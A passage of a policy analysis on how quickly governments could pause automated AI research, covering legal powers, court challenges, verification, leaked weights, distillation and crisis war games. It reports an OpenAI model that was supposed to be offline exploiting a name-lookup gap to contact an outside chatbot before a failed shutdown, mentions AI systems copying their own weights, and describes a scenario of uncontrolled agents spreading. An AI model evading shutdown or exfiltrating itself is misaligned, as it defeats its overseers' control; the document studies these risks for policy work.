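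IFP thinks that CAISI's position in government matters more than its size. It wants the centre to report directly to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, place staff inside the AI companies, and hire outside evaluators. Those staff would already know how a company's research was organised when the government issued an order. Britain's AI Security Institute has plenty of technical experience but tests models by agreement with the companies. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, even if the developer objects, though this power too is tied to the European market.

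All three governments could have the staff and still lack a plan. IFP finds that the US government and the leading companies have not agreed on guidelines for a sudden acceleration in capabilities. It asks CAISI to write guidelines covering what level of risk is unacceptable, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how to move researchers and chips into safer work. Companies wouldn't have to follow them exactly. IFP expects most of the benefit to come from government and industry working through the "day after" together.

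The companies haven't supplied a plan either. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports government intervention to pace AI development but says only that concrete proposals will follow soon. In August, OpenAI was still rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Thirty-five seconds

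Even stopping an AI model, the easy part of carrying out a decision, can be delayed when a tool fails. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and an employee responded three minutes later. TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, so the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

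OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). During the 11-day pause, it investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

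The company now has a much faster switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The switch is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Model output also stops if the system breaks down. 日本時事新聞 explains that the delay occurs because computers briefly store permission to run a model before checking it again, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

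The figure counts from when somebody decides to intervene, so it leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and agree on what to do. It also refers only to model output. Reinforcement learning can't continue without output, because the model learns from its own attempts, but an earlier stage of training, in which the model learns from a fixed body of text, may not need output.

More importantly, OpenAI was giving the order to itself. It controlled the research systems, knew which jobs to stop, had full authority over the staff and didn't have to prove to a rival that it had stopped. A government that compels a company to pause has to obtain that control, knowledge and authority as an outsider, along with a way to prove the pause to rivals.

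Implementation lag would matter less if companies cooperated. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for a slowdown. If the president asked them to pause their automated research, they might do so within days, and nobody would need to settle what the Defense Production Act allows. The rough estimates below show how much the delay depends on cooperation. They are judgements, since no government has tried to pause this kind of research, and some of the steps could overlap.

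| Part of the order | If the company cooperates | If the company resists |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A request may be enough | Weeks under an old law, if judges accept it; perhaps more than a year for a new one |
| Definition of the work | Days, by naming models | Months, as lawyers dispute each term |
| Finding the computers | Hours, from company records | Weeks or months of demands to the company and its cloud providers |
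| Checking compliance | Weeks, starting from company logs | Three months to a year to recruit and train inspectors |
| Rule for restarting | Both sides can negotiate it during the pause | Officials need it before they issue the order |

But cooperation has limits. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and the company used it to fix a security problem that it needed to fix anyway. Halting automated research for six months would be far more expensive, and a company that expected its rivals to cheat might stop cooperating. Axios observed in August that both companies were slowing some of their work but neither was stopping.

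Even companies that want to pause may need the government to have real powers, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call for a slowdown had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A binding order, or an exemption from Congress, would protect companies that wanted to pause together. Some of the months in the right-hand column could therefore delay a halt even if every company involved supported it.

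### An order in court

A company that resists can also sue. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what may follow, although it concerned government contracts, not a halt on research. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk.

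The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under two different laws (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief). The company received the first notice on 4 March. It went to a federal appeals court in Washington five days later, although the law allowed 60 (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). It also sued in California, where a judge suspended the other designation on 26 March.

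On 8 April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation before it, even though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). As a result, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

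At a hearing in May, two of the three judges in Washington questioned whether they could second-guess the defence secretary at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In August the California judge ruled against the government, but OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) reports that the Pentagon went on treating Anthropic as a risk. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

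The September ruling came 205 days after the first notice, and AI time horizons grew more than threefold in that period on METR's trend. The courts delayed the Pentagon by less than 205 days, because the designation challenged in Washington stayed in force throughout and the one challenged in California was in force for about three weeks before a judge suspended it. A lawsuit lengthens the implementation lag mainly if a judge suspends the order while the case continues, and the two courts disagreed on whether to do that for the same company in the same dispute.

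Suspension by a court would matter more for a halt on research than for a ban on government contracts. If a court wrongly suspends a contract ban, the government can drop the supplier later, but a company whose research halt is wrongly suspended may use those weeks to train the model that the order was meant to prevent. Suspension might also be more likely, because a judge would have to consider that stopping a company's main research could harm it far more than losing one customer. However, the Washington judges' reluctance to overrule the defence secretary suggests that a national security argument could outweigh that harm.

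The government can improve its chances in court by applying the order to every leading developer and supporting it with evidence. The California court found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech, and that charge would be harder to make against such an order. Congress could also decide in advance which court hears a challenge, how soon it must rule, and whether the halt continues in the meantime.

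Removing the courts altogether would save more time, but it would be dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. A president who had already tried to punish one developer for its public positions would have an obvious opportunity to misuse such a power.

### Checking a rival

The longest implementation delays arise when the company is in another country. An American official can threaten a domestic company with prosecution, but neither China nor the United States has reason to trust a company from the other country that says it has paused. Each side needs a way to check what the other's chips are doing without learning its commercial or military secrets.

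IFP describes four approaches. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which could indicate what kind of work is running. Secure hardware inside AI chips could help confirm particular facts about how the chips are used. Inspectors could re-run a small random sample of a data centre's work and check whether the results match what its owner reported. Or a trusted AI system could read the confidential records, answer a single question such as whether the owner broke the agreement, and then wipe its memory.

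None of these is ready, and automated research is particularly hard to detect. A large training run may be recognisable from its pattern of power use, but power readings alone may not distinguish AI agents that write and test code for a company's own researchers from agents doing the same for a paying customer. Inspectors could learn more by re-running samples, but only in data centres they know about. IFP therefore wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales.

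Under IFP's programme for developing these tools, engineers would first get AI hardware to experiment on. Teams would then sign mock agreements in a contest, with prizes for cheating undetected or for catching others who cheat. A public-private consortium would also coordinate a pilot data centre that outsiders can verify, which IFP expects to take several attempts.

Project Vela, a precedent that IFP mentions, gives some idea of how long such work can take. This American programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests began in 1959 and launched its first satellites about four years later, in October 1963. AI verification could be quicker, because inspectors can visit data centres, some devices can be added to existing equipment, and AI can help write the software. It could also be slower, because the owner of a data centre controls the building and may want to make the meter give false readings,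 and because any method that relies on new chips has to wait for manufacturers to make them and operators to install them.

A plausible guess is that the programme would take two to five years. If it started in January 2027, it would finish between early 2029 and early 2032. On Todd's extrapolation, near-full automation arrives at the end of 2027, so a one-year window that opened then would close before even the fastest version of the programme was ready. Implementing a precise international agreement could therefore take longer than the window by itself, however quickly the two governments recognised the danger and agreed to act.

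The field has barely 50 people, so even a modest budget could double its size and remove the first months of delay. The later stages are harder to shorten, because engineers have to build a device, let others try to defeat it, and then build a better one.

Governments that couldn't wait for better tools would have to resort to mass inspections or shut down whole data centres. A shutdown is much easier to confirm from outside because idle chips use little power and give off little heat. But it would stop the businesses and public services that rely on those chips. IFP fears that without better tools, "pacing" AI development would become a euphemism for pausing it. Leaders who might have accepted a narrow limit on automated research could well refuse a general shutdown, so the missing technology can lengthen the decision lag too.

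## The case for effect lag: trained models and methods cannot be recalled

A government could shut down every data centre it knows about and still leave the danger in place if somebody had already copied the model to computers it doesn't know about. The weights of a trained model are a computer file. Training the model can take months and a huge number of chips, but the file can be copied as quickly as any other of its size. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission.

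Someone who considers effect lag decisive would say that governments lose control when this copying happens, or when enough people have learned how to build such a model. After that, even if officials recognised the danger at once, agreed on an order in a day and carried it out perfectly, the order might change little. The outcome would then depend on how long it takes to build defences against a technology that cannot be recalled.

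This position is also a reconstruction, but Clymer, Duan and colleagues come close to it in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). After a workshop with 20 experts, they warned of "adaptation lag", in which safety measures and policies fall behind changing capabilities, and "capability proliferation", in which those capabilities spread to more people. Proliferation makes adaptation harder because a leaked system that can do AI research might keep improving itself and become extremely dangerous only months or years later. They write that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. But they also want companies to disclose dangers quickly and governments to have new powers to intervene, which would shorten the recognition and implementation lags rather than the effect lag.

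### What the order is for

The effect lag can be almost nothing or it can last forever, depending on the aim.

| Aim | Effect lag | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the next training run | Close to none | The dangerous model never exists |
| Withdraw a model that one company holds | Hours to days | The company controls every copy |
| Recall a model whose weights have spread | Never complete | Nobody knows where all the copies are |
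| Build defences, such as vaccines or repaired software | Months to years | People have to make, test and install them |

An order against a training run works immediately and for as long as it is in force, provided that it also covers further training of existing models. Withdrawing a model is nearly as quick if nobody else has the weights, as with Fable 5 in June. An order against automated research would have to stop the company's own staff, as well as its customers, from using the model. The company would still have the weights, so the government would have to make sure that nobody secretly started the model again.

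The developer of a closed model, which people can use only through the company's own service, can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses these options by publishing a model's weights. Users can also remove many of the safeguards that developers train into an open-weight model. AISI's testers didn't need to do that with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused to help with hacking tasks but complied after a few repeated requests.

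A government could still order websites to take the weights down, and it could prosecute people who share them. That would reduce the number of new copies and probably discourage most casual users. It would do less to stop criminals and hostile states, the users a government would worry about most.

Defences work no matter who has the model, but they are slow to put in place. In the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and researchers at Moderna designed a vaccine within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, and it took until late 2021 for half of the world's population to receive a dose. Trials, manufacturing and delivery took up nearly all of those 22 months, and they are the steps AI would speed up least.

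Repairing software ought to be faster, because AI can help write the repairs. But publishing a repair also shows attackers where the weakness was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*). So the effect lag of a repair lasts until users install it, not just until the company publishes it.

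Many organisations install updates slowly because they can't risk breaking the systems they depend on. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI risk researcher Papadatos points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. That is a good reason to expect large technology companies to cope, but a hospital would first have to buy such a system and find somebody to run it.

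### How far behind the others are

If nobody steals the weights, how long an order against the leading company stays useful depends on how soon someone else trains and publishes an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

The estimate uses scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

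That test is lenient. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the average gap grew to six months. The gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Epoch AI also gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Leading companies also sometimes don't release their best models. Using 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

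Figures published since May are mostly longer than four months, though they cover narrower skills.

| Source | Published (2026) | Skill | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Overall index | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | July | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 |

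AISI's range runs from a gap of four or five months on short hacking tasks to almost seven months on attacks against whole simulated networks, where it had less data. Its tests of models from most of 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months, so the open models had been catching up. But AISI cautioned that they might not match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

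None of these figures measures the ability to do AI research. They also look backwards, measuring how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. That time depends on the follower's own speed. At 15 points a year, about Anthropic's pace before late 2025, a follower would need more than six months to gain 8 points. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, it would need a little over three months, assuming that Anthropic's version of the index uses the same scale as Epoch AI's.

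### How a lead gets shorter

A company can lose its lead on a finished model as soon as the model is stolen. According to Clymer and colleagues, thieves could use the stolen software to build stronger systems without first assembling a talented team of researchers. An AI system might also copy its own weights out of the company. The known cases are less serious. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Trade secrets help a rival build its own model, which takes longer than running a stolen one.

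Companies can prevent some theft, but Clymer and colleagues expect protection against the most capable attackers to take years of concerted effort. Even a government that ordered better security the day it recognised the danger would therefore face another long effect lag.

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, so it doesn't have to break into anyone's systems. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had another OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

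On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. They described fake accounts, resellers that hid where requests came from, and operators who switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing directed them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

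Some Chinese researchers describe distillation in their own papers, so there is little doubt that it happens. People disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress it explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because the official's account supports tighter controls on access and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit.

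Developers who aren't party to the dispute mostly think the official's version goes too far. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (natolambert) explains that developers mainly use distilled answers to start off a later stage of training, and still have a great deal of work left after that, especially reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers do more of this work. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, beren (2026) agrees that the real leaps come from reinforcement learning, and adds that Chinese companies could pay human experts for similar data, though distillation is cheaper.

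The amounts also vary widely between companies. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange over 16 million messages with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these and Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, DeepSeek's small share was likely to make a negligible difference to its next model.

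Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes a position in between. It guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can let a company reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. This seems the most plausible reading, and it would mean that distillation saves followers a good deal of time but doesn't explain most of what they can do.

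If rivals depend heavily on answers from the leader's models, an order to withdraw those models would slow the rivals down too, and they would need longer than usual to catch up. If they depend on those answers only a little, they would carry on at nearly the same speed. In both cases they would keep the answers they had already collected. A company can prevent distillation of a new model by using it only internally, but governments would then find it harder to see what the model can do.

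Research methods spread when researchers change jobs or talk to each other, and news that something is possible encourages other companies to try it. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Methods spread more slowly than stolen weights because the follower still has to train a model. Epoch AI points out that even a rival that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release might need three months for the training run.

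### When the order comes after the copy

Earlier delays can therefore turn a short effect lag into an endless one. Let D be the recognition, decision and implementation lags added together, and let C be the time until others match the capability that alarmed the government. Both start on the day the leading company first has that capability. An order that makes only the leader withdraw its model has one of two results:

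- If D is less than C, the capability is out of use for C − D months.
- If D is equal to C or greater, others already have it when the order takes effect.

Suppose C is four months and D is six. On 1 January the leading company finishes a model that can run most AI research by itself. On 1 May a developer in another country publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The order takes effect on 1 July and the leader obeys the same day, but by then anyone with the hardware has been able to use an equivalent model for two months.

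If the others are still four months behind on 1 July, they have what the leader had on 1 March, so the order still takes four months of newer progress out of use. But if they keep up their pace, they will reach the leader's July level on 1 November.

Shortening the delay from six months to five would not affect January's capability. The government has to cut the delay by more than two months to have any effect on it, and each month cut beyond those two keeps the capability out of use for a month longer.

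| First three lags together | If others need four months | If others need eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months gained | 6 months gained |
| 3 months | 1 month gained | 5 months gained |
| 6 months | 2 months too late | 2 months gained |
| 9 months | 5 months too late | 1 month too late |

The right-hand column uses IFP's estimate of the gap. If the response takes six months, whether the order arrives in time depends on whether we use Epoch AI's estimate or IFP's. Internal deployment also lengthens C. If the leader uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and others match it four months after the release, C is six months. A government can use the extra two months only if someone inside the company tells it about the model.

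A government that misses this deadline has to rely on defences. If these take 14 months and work on them also begins on 1 July, they will be ready on 1 September of the following year, 16 months after the open-weight model came out. Each month saved on an earlier lag shortens that exposure by a month. But even if the government had recognised the danger, decided and started building on 1 January, the defences would have come ten months too late. In this example, only a shorter effect lag or a much longer C could eliminate the exposure.

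An order could cover the followers as well as the leader. If the followers are in other countries, this would require an international agreement and verification tools that barely exist. The order would also have to come before any of the developers published the weights.

### What a copy can't do without chips

Someone who steals a copy of a model doesn't get the research programme that built it. AI research also needs chips, and AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind the GLM models) combined. If rapid self-improvement takes computing power on Anthropic's scale, a thief with a modest data centre could use the model as a very good research assistant but couldn't set off an intelligence explosion.

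Chips are also easier to control than files. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a city. A government that could halt research in the largest data centres might therefore still prevent an intelligence explosion after the weights had spread. The United States already uses its position in the chip trade to restrict China's access, and said on 16 November that it would tighten those restrictions. Chinese companies can partly get around them by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud.

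Faster research might even lengthen the leader's advantage. Epoch AI expects companies with more chips to run more copies of their best models as researchers, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. C would then grow as the danger grew, unless someone stole the weights.

However, this reply applies much less to using a finished model than to building a stronger one. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Criminals can afford that, and no inspector would notice the computing power it uses. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year or less. Control over chips may therefore preserve a government's ability to stop an intelligence explosion but do little to stop people from using finished models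 for cyberattacks or for help with biological weapons.

Even for research, a small share of the chips might be enough. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a leading developer's chips could support a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. A thief with 1% as many chips would have the equivalent of at least tens of thousands, more than the thousands of people the developer employs. It is unclear whether those AI researchers could make progress if they also had only 1% as many chips for their experiments.

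Clymer and colleagues include this question in their definition of danger. Their higher threshold applies when AI agents can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with "little compute" and little human help. But they define "little compute" as less than 100 times the compute leading developers use for training at the time, so a process that needed 50 times as much would count, although no criminal group and few governments could afford it. A useful threshold for stolen weights would have to be far lower, perhaps a small fraction of the compute used in one leading training run.

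Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the existing evidence can't settle how much computing power is needed. AI companies could find out by checking whether methods that work in small experiments also work in large training runs. If they nearly always do, a thief could do useful research cheaply. If many fail at full size, only someone who can afford full-sized tests will know which ones to keep.

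Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. These figures would help but be hard to interpret, because a company with plenty of chips may run large experiments even when small ones would do. A controlled trial would be better, in which a company gave several similar teams the same AI models but different allowances of chips for a few months, then tested their discoveries in one large model. If a team with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many useful improvements, control over large data centres would offer little protection once the weights had leaked. If it found only about a tenth as many, governments could still slow the research by restricting chips.

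## Where the four positions disagree and what the evidence says

Someone who worries most about leaked weights and someone who worries most about a deadlocked Congress can agree on every fact in the last four sections. They can still disagree about whether clearer evidence would lead to earlier decisions, how fast the danger grows, whether one country can act alone, and whether the four lags are separate enough to rank.

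### Whether better evidence speeds up a decision

Officials who see strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would be expected to act on it if recognition is the obstacle, but to accept it and keep arguing if the obstacle is decision. Nobody seems to have tested this on officials, but similar experiments on the public have had mixed results.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave American adults forecasts that AI would transform work by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the earlier dates made the 2,440 respondents slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely changed their support for retraining or a universal basic income. That counts against the idea that a warning is enough. But people can reasonably doubt a forecast and might react differently to proof that something had already happened.

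Facts about the technology may shift opinion more than dates do. In an experiment reported in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later, working under an algorithm had made little difference to their views on AI in government decisions, whereas factual information shifted opinion significantly. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), which reports a British experiment with 1,041 adults, found that using generative AI made people like it more and did not make them feel more at risk, though it did increase their support for progressive social policy. Officials who use a good chatbot every day may therefore be no more likely to recognise the danger than those who never use one.

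Arguments can change minds quickly when the audience is willing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended an event at Harvard. Of those who knew little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. But the attendees had chosen to come, and a sceptical committee chair would be harder to persuade. After the event, 96% of them agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll and about 40% in a survey of Harvard undergraduates.

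Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI but substantial demand for government intervention. If people already want their governments to act, telling them more about AI may not make a legislature move any faster.

There is less evidence about officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous. Support for regulating AI rose, most of all among Republicans, so a highly visible event may be able to change officials' views, though their policy views still depended heavily on party. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, tested different messages on US state legislators and found that stories about AI's effects engaged them as much as expert information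 did. A vivid incident might therefore engage officials as much as a careful measurement would. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a message mentioning the Hugging Face break-in appealed to both conservatives and liberals, but this was a test of wording in focus groups and did not measure votes.

Waiting for firmer evidence could also make agreement harder, because the parties may take sides in the meantime. *How new issues become polarized* finds that AI policy has broad support from both parties in state legislatures, and attributes this to the issue being new.

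More evidence may not settle the matter, even among experts, as Toner and colleagues found at the CSET workshop. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

They also suggest a reason officials make little use of forecasts. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular action would change that chance. METR's assessment has the same limitation, because it estimates how fast Anthropic is moving, not what a reporting law or a pause would achieve. Evidence would probably speed up decisions more if it compared the options.

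### Where simulated crises stall

War games come closer to the real choice, because players have to recommend something. RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, has run 52 sessions across nine AI crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the programme. A typical session lasts two hours and has two turns, and the situation usually gets worse in the second.

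| Exercise | Runs | Players | What held play up or decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European cyber crisis | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each | Whether this was a national crisis |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in all, 17 of them current or former US officials | Who was behind the attack |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 in each, in RAND's usual format | Whether claims about AI were true, and how much time was left |
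| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 officials, analysts and experts in all | Whether AI had worsened an old threat or created a new one |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8 to 12 in each | Late negotiations between states |
| AI 2027 exercise | More than 30 | 8 to 14 in each | Varied; governments sometimes left control to the leading company |

In RAND's exercises, most of the trouble came from information that players lacked. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. Without an agreed threshold for a crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also couldn't test the model independently, so they had to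 rely on its developer's account.

But these sessions gave some support to every other position. The state had backed FlowGPT's developer, which made it harder to act, because acting meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. International negotiations were too slow for the crisis. In the second turn, an open-weight competitor appeared with the same capabilities and few safeguards, and the government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT.

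*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of what happens when decision-makers learn the missing fact. In the exercise, players advised the US president after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first turn, nobody knew who was responsible. If it was China, players wanted to prepare for war, but if it was an AI system out of control, they wanted China's help to contain it. They couldn't easily do both, so their decision depended on finding out who was responsible.

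In the second turn, set a week later, players learned what they had asked to know. Uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's computer systems. Many players thought the government lacked the means to respond, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. Players also had no ready plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems. Once they had better information, the next obstacles were implementation and effect.

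In the Two Moonshots scenario, players first heard that China was spending $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Then an American company said it had reached AGI and asked for government help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players wanted a quick way to check such claims. But a better test of the company's claim would not have settled their disagreement about how to respond. Given the same briefing, those who cared most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who cared most about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

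The Viral Uplift exercise, about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, gave similarly mixed evidence. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report that players listed biological surveillance and early warning as their top needs, which favours recognition as the delay that matters most. Players also faced choices that more warning wouldn't resolve, such as whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them.

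None of these games can measure how long a real government would take. In RAND's format, a facilitator presses the players for a recommendation within two hours, and play ends before anyone has to carry it out. The games also begin once a crisis is visible, and a cabinet would have much less reason to meet if a company's research had quietly doubled in speed.

The longer games have their own biases. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which two governments and two technology companies compete over several turns. In most games, companies moved faster than governments could plan for. But the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative, and they limited each team to two policy actions per turn. The paper collects the impressions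 of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They noted that governments sometimes acted firmly on safety early and then turned to other things. This is more informative than the companies' lead, because no rule required it.

The AI 2027 exercise starts even later. AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that play opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the model's weights. The exercise's designers thought major government intervention was unlikely before then. Past players include AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Most runs end in superintelligence, and the governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel". However, Adler explains in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that each half-hour round stands for a few months. The players representing a government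 have very little time to talk, so the governments' slowness in the game is partly a result of its design.

The experiments and games suggest that evidence helps most when officials disagree about what is happening, and much less when they disagree about what they want. The US task force's report, due on 1 February 2027, could show whether Washington is held up more by recognising the speed-up or by deciding what to do about it. If the task force accepts that AI has roughly doubled the pace of research at a leading company, and six months pass without any binding measure, people who think slow recognition is the main problem should reconsider. People who blame slow decisions should reconsider if Congress obtains METR's unredacted evidence and quickly passes a bill it had been ignoring. An easier test would be to randomly assign congressional offices to briefings with or without the companies'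 internal measurements, then compare which policies each group was ready to support.

### The same lags in three windows

The ranking of the lags also depends on how fast AI advances. The next table lists an assumed length for each lag for four measures from the earlier sections. It compares these lengths with windows of 36, 12 and 4 months, which represent several years, about a year and a few months. The window and the recognition lag both start at the first usable warning.

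All the lengths are assumptions, though some have a basis in earlier sections. Fourteen months for a new law is about how long the two faster of the three federal examples took. Forty-two months for verification tools is the midpoint of the two-to-five-year guess. Eighteen months for defences is slightly less than it took to get a first Covid vaccine dose to half the world. The other lengths are rounder guesses.

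| Measure | Recognition + decision + implementation + effect (months) | 36-month window | 12-month window | 4-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by companies that cooperate | 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 | In time | In time | Late, but no lag exceeds it alone |
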